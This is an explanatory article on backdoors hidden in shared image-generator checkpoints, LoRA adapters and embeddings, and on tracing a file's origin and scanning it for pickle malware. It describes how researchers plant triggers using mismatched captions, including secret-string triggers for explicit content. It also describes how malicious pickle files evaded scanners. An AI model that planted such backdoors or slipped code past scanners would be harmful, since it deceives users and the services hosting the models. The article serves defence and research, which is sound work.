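# Backdoored community checkpoints, LoRA adapters and merges for image generators

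## What a community image-model file contains and what a backdoor in it does

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion, whose developers published its weights in 2022, is the best-known generator that people can download and run on their own computers. Hobbyists and companies retrain such generators on their own pictures to add a drawing style, a character or a product. They share the results on hubs, which are sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face where users upload and download model files. *Customization under Fire* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 868,069 adapters (small add-on files for a generator) that Civitai trained in a single month.

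A community image-model file contains weights, a long list of numbers that the generator multiplies and adds to make a picture. Nobody can tell what pictures the weights will produce by reading them, so a file can hide a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that stays dormant until a chosen condition occurs. How much a file could hide depends on which part of the generator it changes.

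### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion and its many descendants are latent diffusion models. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it bit by bit, and a latent diffusion model does this on a compressed version of the picture. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, a denoising network uses those numbers to turn noise into a compressed picture, and an image decoder expands the result into pixels. In the first version of Stable Diffusion, the denoising network has 860 million weights and the text encoder has 123 million, according to a copy of the developers' README on GitLink.

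Given the prompt "a red bicycle on a beach", the text encoder first splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with its index in a fixed dictionary. Each index points to one embedding vector, a row of numbers that stands for that token. The encoder then transforms these vectors into a conditioning code for the whole prompt. *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) describes these steps because its method intervenes when the embedding vectors are looked up. Stable Diffusion uses the text half of CLIP, a model already trained to match pictures with captions. Its developers left that encoder fixed, according to the Hugging Face model card *stable diffusion v1 1*.

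The denoising network then starts from a block of random numbers. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the compression shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 8 and keeps four values per position. This reduces a 512 × 512 picture with three colour values per pixel from 786,432 numbers to 16,384 (64 × 64 × 4), or 48 times fewer. At each step the network estimates the noise in the block and the program removes some of it. Chen and colleagues used 30 steps for the images in their experiments.

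The words enter at each step through an operation known as cross-attention. Every position in the compressed picture produces a query Q. Every token of the prompt produces a key K and a value V, which the network obtains by multiplying the token's vector by two weight matrices, W_K and W_V. The operation is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax turns the match between one position's query and all the keys into shares that add up to one, and the position receives the values mixed in those shares. Suppose a spot near the middle of the picture gives 0.6 to "bicycle", 0.3 to "red" and 0.1 to everything else. Then a red bicycle takes shape there. Changing W_K and W_V changes what a given phrase brings into the picture, and one of the attacks that Chen and colleagues built works on exactly these matrices. After the last step the decoder produces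 the pixels in a single pass.

The training objective explains why any of this is open to abuse. Developers take a picture with its caption y, compress it, add known noise ε to get a noisy version z_t at step t, and adjust the weights to make this quantity small:

E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c(y))‖² ].

Here ε_θ is the denoising network's estimate of the noise, and c(y) is the encoded caption that conditions it. The formula has no term for whether the caption matches the image. If someone fine-tunes on pictures of a backpack with captions about a dog, the loss falls as the model learns to draw backpacks for those captions.

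In older models the denoising network is a UNet, a convolutional design that Rombach and colleagues chose because it suits spatial data. Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 use a transformer instead, as Hugging Face's *LoRA* page notes. Old and new models are divided into much the same parts, so a reader can ask which parts a file affects in either case.

### What each kind of file changes

A checkpoint holds all the weights of a generator. Its text encoder, denoising network and decoder may be in one file or in separate subfolders, according to Hugging Face's *Model files and layouts*. DreamBooth, which retrains the diffusion model on a few pictures of one subject, also produces a checkpoint, usually of a few gigabytes. The uploader of a checkpoint could have changed any of its weights, and the file contains no original copy for comparison.

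People on model hubs use the word "checkpoint" more loosely, and a file described that way may lack part of the model. In a forum thread, *How to use single-file diffuser checkpoints*, a user reports that the single file for FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, failed to load because a text encoder's weights were missing. Anyone who uses such a file has to get the missing part elsewhere, and then has two sources to check.

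A LoRA adapter holds only changes. The name stands for low-rank adaptation, a technique that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for language models. Let W be one weight matrix of the original model, with d rows and k columns. The adapter supplies two thin matrices: B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is much smaller than d or k. The model then runs with

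W′ = W + αBA.

The product BA has the same shape as W, so the program can add them entry by entry. The user sets the adapter's strength, α, which multiplies BA before the addition. If one entry of W is 0.50 and the matching entry of BA is 0.10, the model uses 0.60 at α = 1, 0.55 at α = 0.5 and the original 0.50 at α = 0. Civitai's pages list a recommended strength for each adapter. Hu and colleagues instead use α for a constant in the factor α/r, which scales BA during training.

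LoRA saves space because its two matrices, A and B, are thin. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has text vectors of 768 numbers and layer widths from 320 to 1,280, according to the configuration on Hugging Face's *sd v1 5 unet* page. In a layer of width 320, the key matrix W_K has 320 × 768 = 245,760 entries. At rank 8, B has 320 × 8 = 2,560 entries and A has 8 × 768 = 6,144, for a total of 8,704, about 28 times fewer. In a layer of width 1,280, the full matrix has 983,040 entries and the pair has 16,384, which is 60 times fewer. Many layers get no adapter, so the saving on the whole file is larger. For the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the size from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes at rank 4. Chen and colleagues report that adapters for image generators are often 2 to 200 megabytes.

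A small LoRA file can still affect much of an image generator, because programs can load its weights into the denoising network, the text encoder or both. Chen and colleagues also found that the success of their planted behaviours rose with the rank and then levelled off, at ranks that kept the file small. A cautious user can undo the addition, because the program can subtract BA to recover W and restore the model as it was before the adapter. If somebody saves the sum as a merged file, a user can't do this from that file alone, because it doesn't contain B and A as separate matrices.

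A textual-inversion embedding is smaller by several orders of magnitude. Gal and colleagues take three to five pictures of a subject, keep the text encoder and the denoising network frozen, and search for one new word vector that makes the model reproduce the subject when the prompt contains an invented word. The file stores one or a few such vectors. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a vector is 768 numbers, about 3 kilobytes at four bytes each, consistent with the "few KBs" in Hugging Face's *Load adapters*. Because the generator's weights don't change, an embedding can only produce pictures that the generator could already make. It has no effect on a prompt that omits its word, but users sometimes put such a word into every prompt. Hugging Face describes "negative embeddings", which people load as a standing instruction to avoid blur or extra fingers.

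### Backdoor, trigger and target

A backdoor has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a target, the output that the attacker wants the trigger to produce. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) give a harmless example in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They trained a model so that prompts containing the phrase "beautiful car" produced pictures of a particular Chow Chow dog. In the version they built with textual inversion, prompts with "beautiful" alone, "car" alone or "dog" still produced the expected images. Most triggers are phrases, but an attacker can use any condition they can foresee, including the presence of a second adapter.

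The hubs also use "trigger" in a harmless sense. An adapter's page on Civitai lists one or more "trigger words", which the user must type to call up the advertised style or character. A DreamBooth checkpoint that Hugging Face uses as an example, trained on ten drawings by the comics artist Hergé, needs the made-up word "herge_style" in the prompt. The model's page lists these activation words but not a backdoor's trigger.

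Who is harmed depends largely on who types the trigger. Chen and colleagues built two kinds of attack, concept hijacking and task injection. In concept hijacking, the trigger is a common word, so ordinary users set it off without knowing. For example, "sportswear" adds a Nike logo to the image. In task injection, the trigger is a secret string that hardly anyone would type by accident, and the target is sexual or gory imagery. The harm falls on the service that hosts the adapter, because an outsider who knows the string can use the service to generate images it forbids. Chen and colleagues suggest that the attacker could sell the string. An attacker could also pair a common phrase with an explicit target, and Huang and colleagues warn that users would then see sexual content they had not asked for.

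### Uploader, hub and user

The uploader has full control of the training and chooses where to publish the file. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know what prompts the victim will type. Chen and colleagues add that the attacker does not know which base model the user will put an adapter on, which other adapters will run beside it, or how the hub's own detection works. They also assume that the attacker has consumer-grade hardware, a few home-made training pictures and no influence over the large public datasets. These modest requirements make the threat more plausible than older attacks that depended on poisoning a web-scale collection.

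Chen and colleagues studied two model-sharing sites, Civitai and Liblib. They describe automatic and human review of preview images and a comparison that catches copies of existing models, but they found no tool that examines the weights for hidden functions. A backdoor that stays inactive while the uploader makes the previews passes this kind of review because the previews look normal.

Users choose files by previews, ratings and download counts. They often swap the base model, change an adapter's strength or combine several adapters. Each of these changes may weaken a backdoor, so the attacker has to plan for them. Users also often upload the result as a new file, and may pass on a hidden function without knowing it. A person deciding whether to trust a file therefore has to consider both dishonest uploaders and honest ones who used a backdoored component. A company that runs the model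 for its customers also takes on the hub's responsibilities.

### Malicious code, hidden triggers, explicit models and drift

Complaints about a "bad" model file run together four problems that need different remedies.

Python's pickle format, common in .ckpt and .bin files, can carry malicious code that runs on the user's computer when a program opens the file. This happens before the model generates an image and requires no prompt. Hugging Face recommends the safetensors format, which stores only arrays of numbers, and suggests converting older files to it. Conversion removes the code but copies the weights unchanged, so any backdoor in the weights remains.

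A model file with a hidden trigger opens safely, unlike one that carries malicious code. It contains nothing a malware scanner would recognise, because the planted behaviour is stored as ordinary numbers in the model's weights. The harm appears only in the generated images, and only when the trigger is present. Finding it requires running the model or studying its internal responses, whereas checking for malicious code requires a file scan.

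A model openly made for explicit images may produce the same pictures as a backdoored one, but its uploader has described it correctly and the user has chosen it knowingly. For a host, the advertised content raises questions of policy and law, not deception. The model can still carry a backdoor that does something the uploader has not disclosed.

Drift is the hardest to distinguish from a backdoor. A model can drift towards explicit images because its training pictures leaned that way, although nobody chose a trigger or wanted the result. The natural check is to compare the model with clean ones. In a test by Chen and colleagues, a clean, untampered adapter produced the brand logo in 2% of images without the trigger and 4% with it. It produced no sexual images in either case, but this doesn't show how often adapters trained on more suggestive pictures would produce them. Chen and colleagues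 subtract the clean adapter's rate before attributing accidental appearances to the attack.

The pattern across many images distinguishes a backdoor from drift better than any single picture. Drift should appear at a modest rate across many related prompts, while a well-made backdoor produces its target almost never without the trigger and almost always with it. Weak backdoors are harder to tell from drift. Huang and colleagues used DreamBooth to make one that was supposed to show a particular bowl whenever the prompt mentioned "[V] car", but it did so 44% of the time. Intent is even harder to establish. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker could pass off a planted logo as a random artefact of the generator, and a hub would struggle to prove otherwise.

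### How studies measure an attack

Researchers use a few metrics to measure how reliably a backdoor works and how little it affects the model's other behavior. The table shows what counts as a good value for an attacker and for a defender.

| Measure | What it is | Good for the images | What it means in a study of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of triggered generations that show the target | Low | High means a reliable backdoor |
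| Accidental trigger rate | Share of generations that show the target without the trigger | Low | Low also means a backdoor that is hard to stumble on |
| FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) | Distance between two sets of images, taken as a whole | Low | Low against a clean model means little visible side effect |
| CLIP score | How well an image matches its prompt, as the CLIP model rates it | High | Unchanged from the clean model means little side effect |
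| LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) | Visual difference between two images | Low, when the two should look alike | Low against a clean model means little side effect |

A backdoor's measured success rate depends on how accurately the images are judged. Huang and colleagues generated 100 images per prompt, used CLIP to classify each as closer to the trigger's ordinary meaning or to the attacker's object, and reported the fraction classified as the attacker's object. This works for objects such as dogs and cars. For less clear-cut targets, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to look for the target in each image, and people then checked the images it had rejected. On 500 hand-labelled images, the automatic judge missed about 14% of the sexual images and wrongly flagged none. Success rates for explicit content that rely on software alone are therefore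 likely to be somewhat too low.

How often a trigger works also depends on the rest of the prompt. Chen and colleagues altered one adapter to plant phishing links in pictures. It did so in 97.8% of images when the prompt contained both the trigger and the adapter's normal activation word, but in 10.8% when the prompt contained the trigger alone. Another adapter, altered to produce gore, did so in 28.4% of images with both and 98.0% with the trigger alone. A tester who tries a suspicious word in only one kind of prompt may well miss the backdoor.

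FID was designed to measure image quality by comparing generated images with real ones. Backdoor research often compares them with a clean model's images instead, to measure the backdoor's side effects. As a baseline, Huang and colleagues compared backpack images from a clean model under two different random seeds, which set the initial noise, and got an FID of 10.58. Models with a textual-inversion backdoor averaged 10.22 on the same harmless prompt. Models with a DreamBooth backdoor averaged 82.34, and only 9% of their images passed as backpacks, against 98% for the clean model. Someone using one of these DreamBooth models would notice a problem long before encountering the trigger.

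Chen and colleagues ran the same comparison with a clean adapter and got an FID of 186.12 and an LPIPS of 0.47 by changing only the seed. The gap between 10 and 186 probably has much to do with the images, since the earlier study used 100 pictures of one object and the later one used 500 pictures from 50 varied captions. An FID of 150 would be alarming in the earlier study but unremarkable in the later one. Without a trigger in the prompt, the poisoned adapters had FIDs of 89.59 to 213.50 and LPIPS values of 0.23 to 0.52, ranges that include the clean baseline. Their CLIP scores stayed within 3% of those of the clean adapters, and at most 4% of the untriggered images showed the target. On these measures, the poisoned adapters hardly stand out from ordinary variation.

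All of these comparisons need a clean version of the suspect file, which researchers have because they made the poisoned one themselves. A person who downloads an adapter usually has only the base model to compare it with, and an adapter is meant to change the base model's pictures.

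## Tracing a file's source before downloading it

Someone with no clean copy to compare with a suspect file can still trace where it came from. The origin shows which account to hold responsible, which exact file the user has, and which earlier models might have passed a backdoor on to it, but not whether it contains a hidden trigger. Hubs show much of this information, but uploaders enter a good deal of it themselves and nobody checks it.

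### How many files there are, and of what kind

In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) used Civitai's public programming interface to count 231,252 models on the site as of 19 January 2025. Counting textual-inversion embeddings as adapters, they found 221,304 adapters and 9,948 checkpoints. Adapters need a separate checkpoint to run, so users of nearly 96% of the models have at least two files to trace.

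Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, measured a narrower group across eight hubs, the image generators that uploaders openly advertise for purposes that hubs prohibit or restrict. They combined the written policies of seven hubs into ten categories, drew 99 search terms from them and searched all eight hubs. After removing other kinds of file, they had 42,906 candidate checkpoints and LoRA adapters. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify each file by its title, tags, description and sample pictures. It identified 28,948 that clearly make images from text and marked 23,947 of these as advertised for at least one restricted purpose. The data run to 31 May 2026.

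Two people checked GPT-5's restricted-purpose labels on 500 random files. About 12% of the labels it assigned were wrong, and it missed about 6% of those it should have assigned. In one case it mistook a copyright disclaimer for evidence of infringement.

Of the 23,947 files, 22,806 are LoRA adapters and 1,141 are checkpoints. Civitai holds 10,678 of them, and CivArchive, a site that indexes models from other hubs, lists 8,318. Sexual content accounts for 75.74%, copyrighted characters and other intellectual property for 37.85% and violence for 3.91%, with many files in more than one category. The files make up 83% of the image generators that the search found, but the search words were chosen to find such files, so the percentage can't be applied to hubs as a whole. Wang and colleagues also count each version, and each copy on another hub, as a separate file.

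Most of these files are the openly explicit kind, and the study did not look for backdoors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reading model pages can miss an uploader who conceals a harmful purpose. They also generated images with 170 of the files and had another model score them for harmfulness from 1 to 5. On prompts that matched a file's advertised purpose, the files raised the average score from 3.07 for the base models to 3.42 without their activation words and 3.49 with them.

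### What to record, and who supplied it

A user should fill in the same few entries for every file. The table gives the place where each hub shows them.

| Entry | Civitai | Hugging Face | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader | Username, with a list of the account's published models | Account name in the repository's address | The site, but anyone can open an account |
| Exact version | Version number and publication date | Commit identifier, which marks one saved state of the repository | The site |
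| Hash | SHA-256 and five other kinds | SHA-256 on the page of a large file | The site, from the file |
| Base model | A family name such as "Illustrious" | "base_model" entry in the model card | The uploader |
| Parents of a merge | A "Merge" label for checkpoints, with no field for the parents' names | Several names in the "base_model" entry | The uploader |
| Training data | The description, and occasionally a file | "datasets" entry in the model card | The uploader |
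| Re-upload | No field | No field | Nobody, unless the uploader mentions it |

The hash is the most reliable entry. A SHA-256 hash is a string of 64 characters that a program computes from a file's contents, and changing a single byte produces a different string. Civitai's *ModelHash* documents the site's service for computing hashes from the file itself. In the example record in Civitai's *Model versions*, the short code labelled AutoV2 is the first ten characters of the SHA-256, so a user should write down all 64.

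A model's name isn't enough to identify a file. One Civitai page can hold many versions, each with its own files, and a Hugging Face repository can change while its name stays the same. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes a flaw in Diffusers, a library that many people use to load image generators. An attacker could have exploited it by briefly putting a malicious configuration into a repository and then restoring the original. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in May 2026, but a user who had recorded only the repository's name could not have told afterwards which version they had downloaded.

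The entries that matter most for inherited backdoors are claims by the uploader. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that a model card is a text file the uploader edits. The site can work out whether a model is an adapter, a merge or a fine-tune of its base, but the uploader names the parent models. Hugging Face doesn't require a card. Civitai lists only a family as the base model, and a family such as "Illustrious" covers many checkpoints by many people. An adapter trained on someone else's backdoored merge could therefore carry the same label as one trained on the original.

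In the collection that Wang and colleagues studied, 92.43% of the files name a base model and 77.19% list activation words, but only 26 files name their training data in a structured field. All 26 are on Hugging Face, where the collection has 621 files. On other hubs, a few uploaders mention their data sources in the description.

A safetensors file may also contain the training settings and picture captions, which some adapter-training programs save as metadata. Wagner and Cetinic read this metadata from the 40,000 most-downloaded models on Civitai and could identify the captioning tool for about 11,000. About half of the files with readable captions had at least one sexual tag, which can warn a user that a model may drift toward sexual content even if its page doesn't mention it. However, the metadata is ordinary text that an uploader can edit or delete before publishing.

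A file trained on Civitai's own service has a somewhat more trustworthy origin, because the site's program should have produced the weights. Civitai's *Models* documents a filter that finds such files. However, the uploader still chose the pictures and captions, and pictures with mismatched captions are enough to plant a trigger.

The same documentation describes a filter that lists everything an account has published. The filter omits unpublished versions, and its results don't include the account's age. A short list is normal. Wang and colleagues traced their 23,947 files to 7,372 accounts, an average of about three each, although 14 accounts had more than 100. A long history is more reassuring because the uploader has a reputation to lose, but accounts can change hands. Links on the page can also connect accounts. Wang and colleagues used shared order forms and contact details to tie 668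 models on three hubs to one business that makes adapters on commission.

### Finding the original of a copied file

Many files on hubs are copies. Wang and colleagues found that hubs had taken 9,760 of the 23,947 files (40.76%) from other sites. CivArchive and TensorArt link these copies to the original page, SeaArt gives only the name of the source site, and LiblibAI discloses that a model is a copy without naming the source. Copies that individual users make may have no label. Four developers pasted 107 politically sensitive Chinese phrases into the descriptions of 12 models so that they could find unauthorized copies with a web search. They also hoped that strict hubs would block the copies.

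A hash is a better way to trace a copy. Anyone can submit one to Civitai, which returns the version that contains the matching file, so a user who finds an adapter elsewhere can look for its page there. A match means the two files are identical. A failed search is weaker evidence, because Civitai gives the same "not found" response for a file it never had and one whose version is no longer published. A search can also fail because converting a file to safetensors or saving it at lower precision changes its hash.

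A file's hash is sometimes the only clue to its source. Wang and colleagues examined 942 Hugging Face repositories that store files for CivArchive, which also preserves deleted models, and found that 80% had a missing or empty model card.

Files also reach a company without anyone visiting a hub. Wang and colleagues searched GitHub for the files' names and identifiers and found 1,102 projects that use 216 of the files. A company that installs such a project needs a record for each model the project downloads.

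Suppose a small studio finds an adapter for ink drawings of ports in a Hugging Face repository that has no model card. It submits the hash to Civitai and finds an older page under a different account. Its record might look like this, with every detail invented:

| Entry | What the studio writes down | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Found at | Hugging Face, account "styledump_04", commit 9c41e07, 2 June 2026 | Who runs the account |
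| SHA-256 | 5be0…a71c, written out in full | Nothing, once the studio recomputes it after downloading |
| Probable original | Civitai, "Inkwash Harbour", version 2, 11 February 2026, same hash | Whether an older copy exists elsewhere |
| Uploader | "tidepool_ada", nine other style adapters since 2024 | Real identity, and any files since withdrawn |
| Base model | Illustrious | Which checkpoint of that family |
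| Parents | None listed | Whether the maker mixed in another adapter |
| Training data | "70 scans of old harbour prints" | Whether this is true, and how the maker captioned them |
| Activation word | "inkharbour" | Whether other words have an effect |

From the record, the studio knows which page to watch and which account to ask about the prints. If someone later reports a problem with version 2, the studio can search its systems for the hash. The gaps in the third column are also a reason to test the adapter, since nothing in the record rules out a second activation word.

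Odd activation words are common, so one alone would not be a sign of trouble. Wang and colleagues collected 202,617 listed activation words and phrases and compared their meanings with each model's description and purpose. About 27% had little to do with either, and one developer used their own account identifier on 74 models. One model had 499 activation words, so a reader would struggle to spot an unusual one.

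### Downloads, ratings and previews

Download counts and ratings are weak evidence that a file is safe, because few users test for hidden behaviour and an adapter seems ordinary to anyone who never types the trigger. Popularity is more informative when the trigger is a common word and the target is conspicuous, because some of a hundred thousand users would probably complain, but it is no evidence when the trigger is a secret string.

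Attackers can also inflate download and like counts. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours, probably because the counts were artificially inflated. The repository spread password-stealing software rather than a backdoored model, but someone promoting a backdoored adapter could use the same trick.

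Download counts are hard to compare between sites even when nobody has inflated them. The files that Wang and colleagues studied averaged 23,023 downloads on CivArchive, 1,549 on Civitai and fewer than three on TensorArt.

A mistake also does more harm when the file is popular. EasyNegative, a negative embedding, was the most-downloaded adapter on Civitai in January 2025, with 594,253 downloads, according to Wagner and Cetinic. About a third of the 30 most-downloaded adapters were embeddings, most of them negative. People add negative embeddings to prompts by habit, so a backdoor in one could affect pictures of any subject.

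Preview images come from the uploader, who can leave the trigger out of the prompts. Civitai also filters previews by the viewer's settings and region, so a reviewer on a restricted connection doesn't see the explicit ones. Images posted by other users are better evidence because the uploader didn't choose the prompts, and many include a record of the models and adapters used to make them. A secret trigger string is still unlikely to appear in any of their prompts.

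### Malicious triggers outside research

One web search and one news search found no documented case of an image-model file on a hub with a malicious trigger, apart from researchers' demonstrations. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, claims that backdoored models have already appeared "in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration that put a language model altered to produce falsehoods on a public hub. Criminals do upload malware to hubs. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) reports five malicious repositories among 3.27 million scanned on Hugging Face, but these contained malicious code or instructions to run it, which is a different threat from a backdoored model.

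The closest real case seems to involve no malice. *PonyXL Notes*, an anonymous collection of user tips and a weak source, describes style codes that the maker of Pony Diffusion had obscured. Pony Diffusion is one of the most widely used community checkpoints, and 4,779 of the files in Wang and colleagues' collection build on it or its relatives. According to the notes, someone generated an image for every three-letter string, about 17,000 in all, and recorded which ones changed the style. If the account is right, the model responded to codes that its page didn't list, and users found them only through exhaustive trial. The same method would fail on a longer secret, because there are about 209 billion eight-letter strings.

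The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none exist, because hardly anyone has looked. Wang and colleagues judged files by what their pages advertise. Wagner and Cetinic ran the ten most popular checkpoints, but only with the prompts "woman" and "man", which would miss almost any trigger.

Victims may not recognize an attack either. Those ten checkpoints mostly drew women nude in response to the single word "woman". A user who gets an explicit picture they didn't ask for has an obvious innocent explanation and little reason to suspect a planted trigger. If an attacker uses a secret string to attack a hosting service, its operators may see only a forbidden image and blame their own filter.

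There is also reason to think hidden explicit triggers are rare, since anyone who wants explicit images can choose from thousands of openly advertised files and has little need to hide the ability in an innocent-looking one. This argument doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to embarrass a service or slip advertising into other people's pictures. Commercial promoters already use these hubs. Wang and colleagues found 40 models whose pages openly advertised a service for mass-producing social-media accounts.

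## Scanning the file for malicious code

The malware that criminals have put on model hubs runs as code on the user's computer. A scanner can look for code without opening the model, so hubs scan files automatically. How useful the result is depends on the file's format, because only some formats can carry code.

### Why opening a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object to disk. PyTorch, the library that runs most image generators, uses it by default for model weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out one after another to rebuild the saved object. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains which instructions are dangerous. One kind fetches a function from a Python module, and another calls that function with values taken from the file. A harmless checkpoint needs both to rebuild its arrays of weights, but a malicious one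 can use them to fetch `exec`, a built-in function that runs text as Python code, and pass it a program stored as text in the file.

Hugging Face demonstrates that loading a file can run hidden code, using a harmless file that held a short sentence and an instruction to print a message. When Python loaded the file, it printed the message and then returned the sentence intact. A checkpoint with hidden code could likewise load normally and generate good images. Even a textual-inversion embedding, which holds only a few kilobytes of numbers, can carry a program if it is stored in a .pt file.

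PyTorch has a restricted mode, `weights_only`, that limits which functions a pickle file can call while it loads. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors security threats, noted in early 2025 that PyTorch was moving toward turning this mode on by default, but still advised users to scan files. An older installation, or a program that turns the mode off, will run any code the file contains.

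The safetensors format prevents malicious code from running when a file is loaded, because the file contains no instructions to carry out. It has a header, which lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array, and a data section with the numbers. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. According to Hugging Face's *What is safetensors?*, the format holds "the exact same data" as a pickle-based file, and its first aim is to prevent a takeover of the user's computer.

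An audit by the security company Trail of Bits (2023) found that the safetensors loader did not at first properly check the header against the size of the data section, so somebody could append other data and the file would remain valid. Two programs could then have read the same file as different models. The current loader refuses a file unless the arrays in its header fill the data section exactly. EleutherAI, one of the organisations behind the audit, reported its outcome in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* and announced that Hugging Face's Transformers library would install safetensors automatically.

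This protection covers only the weights file. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) describes a fake OpenAI repository that spread password-stealing software. The malicious code was in `loader.py`, a script that downloaded the malware when someone ran it on Windows, so the weights' format made no difference. The Hacker News lists six more repositories, all under one account, with a similar script. Someone who wants a LoRA adapter needs only the adapter file, not any scripts that come with it.

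### What the hubs' scanners examine

Hugging Face scans every file for malware each time an uploader saves a change. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes the "ok" and "infected" badges for files, and a warning that appears when any file in a repository is unsafe. A file without a badge has not passed, and its scan may be waiting, still running, or have failed.

Cisco now scans every public file on Hugging Face with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program developed by its security group. Cisco has added detection of dangerous loading instructions in .pt and .pkl files, so the warning in Hugging Face's older documentation that ClamAV doesn't catch pickle exploits is out of date.

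A second scan applies only to pickle-based files. It lists the functions that the file would import, without running any of them, and Hugging Face shows the list next to the file with suspicious names highlighted. Functions that rebuild arrays are expected in a weights file, but there is no good reason for the file to import a function that runs system commands. Hugging Face cautions that the check is "not 100% foolproof" and that it doesn't audit Python packages for safety.

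Three outside companies add their own results:

- Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, looks for exploits in pickle, Keras (another machine-learning format) and other files in public repositories, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the company. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* dates the partnership to October 2024 and reports four new detection modules since then.
- JFrog's scanner starts from the observation that code inside a model file is often harmless. When it finds code, it analyses what the code would do, to cut down on false alarms. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog describes this.
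- Since 23 October 2025, file pages have also shown results from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines. VirusTotal (2025) explains that an unsafe result links to its full public report.

The "Backdoor Threats" heading in these reports could mislead someone who is worried about backdoors. A sample report on Palo Alto Networks' *ScanMe / Models*, which uses the same threat codes as Protect AI, lists nothing under that heading. The findings it does list, each rated "Suspicious" or "Unsafe", all concern code or unsafe operations that run when a program loads or uses the model. None of them comes from generating images and looking for a trigger.

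People who download from the command line don't see the badges. In the forum thread *Is there any way to get model scan results*, a user points to an option in Hugging Face's API that returns the scan results with the list of files. A company can use it to check the results before downloading anything.

Civitai publishes less detail. Its documented file records list a pickle scan result and a virus scan result for each file, along with its format and hashes. The example record, for a popular safetensors checkpoint, shows "Success" for both scans. Civitai's *ModelClamScan* documents a ClamAV check, so the two largest hubs use the same antivirus program. The file record doesn't explain what the pickle scan looks for. For a safetensors file, "Success" on that scan probably means only that there were no pickle instructions to find. Civitai's *ModelParseMetadata* describes a service that can read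 a safetensors file's header, but it extracts information and doesn't look for threats.

Arc en Ciel, a smaller image-model hub, describes a stricter policy in *Trust*. It blocks pickle-based weights from normal download even when they load in PyTorch's restricted mode, and it blocks files hosted elsewhere until it has checked a local copy. These are the hub's own claims.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai | Arc en Ciel |
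|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus | ClamAV on every file, plus VirusTotal | ClamAV | ClamAV on pickle-based uploads |
| Pickle check | List of imported functions | A result for each file, with no account of the method | Loading in a restricted mode |
| Other checks | Protect AI and JFrog | Reads the safetensors header | Checks that the file's structure fits its format |
| What the user gets | Badges, warnings and reports | Two result fields in the file's record | Normal download only for files marked "CLEAN" |

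Most of these checks have little to examine in a safetensors adapter, which has no pickle instructions to list. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* names nine file types that the company's product, Xray, scans for malicious code, and safetensors isn't among them. An antivirus engine can still search the file for known malware, but a valid safetensors file should pass all of these checks, whatever its weights do.

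### How malware gets past the scanners

Pickle scanners have repeatedly missed malicious files, partly because they often work from a list of functions known to be dangerous. Karlo Zanki of the security company ReversingLabs describes Hugging Face's tool, Picklescan, this way in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. Python has a huge number of functions, and a dangerous one that nobody has listed will pass. Hugging Face's documentation proposes listing permitted functions instead and warning about any file that imports something else. That would catch unfamiliar attacks but raise more false alarms.

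A scanner can also read a file differently from the program that loads it. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models with deliberately damaged pickle data. Picklescan showed an error when it reached the damage and did not flag the dangerous functions, although Python would have run the code before reaching the damaged part. The code connected the victim's computer to an outside address and gave control of the computer to whoever ran that address. The models seem to have gone unnoticed for more than eight months. ReversingLabs, which found them, thought they were more likely a test of a new method than an active attack. Hugging Face removed them and improved its detection of damaged files. A scan error should therefore count as a failed scan.

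Scanners support different formats and can disagree about the same file. Promptfoo's *Open Sourcing ModelAudit* describes a TFLite model (a format mostly for phones) with four malicious operations that every scanner on Hugging Face missed, partly because two of them couldn't read TFLite. The article also reports that, for one pickle file, VirusTotal, JFrog and ModelScan found no issue, Picklescan listed suspicious imports, ClamAV marked the file "Suspicious", and Promptfoo's own scanner rated it critical. Promptfoo chose these examples to promote its scanner, so they don't show how often each tool is wrong.

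False alarms matter too, because people learn to ignore warnings. *Detecting AI Pickling* compared four inspection tools on a collection of clean files and files with planted code. The tools could detect the planted code before anyone loaded a file, but some also flagged many harmless models. JFrog warns that Hugging Face may label a model dangerous when Xray doesn't, and vice versa. For image models, users can usually avoid having to decide which scanner is right by downloading a safetensors copy, if the uploader offers one.

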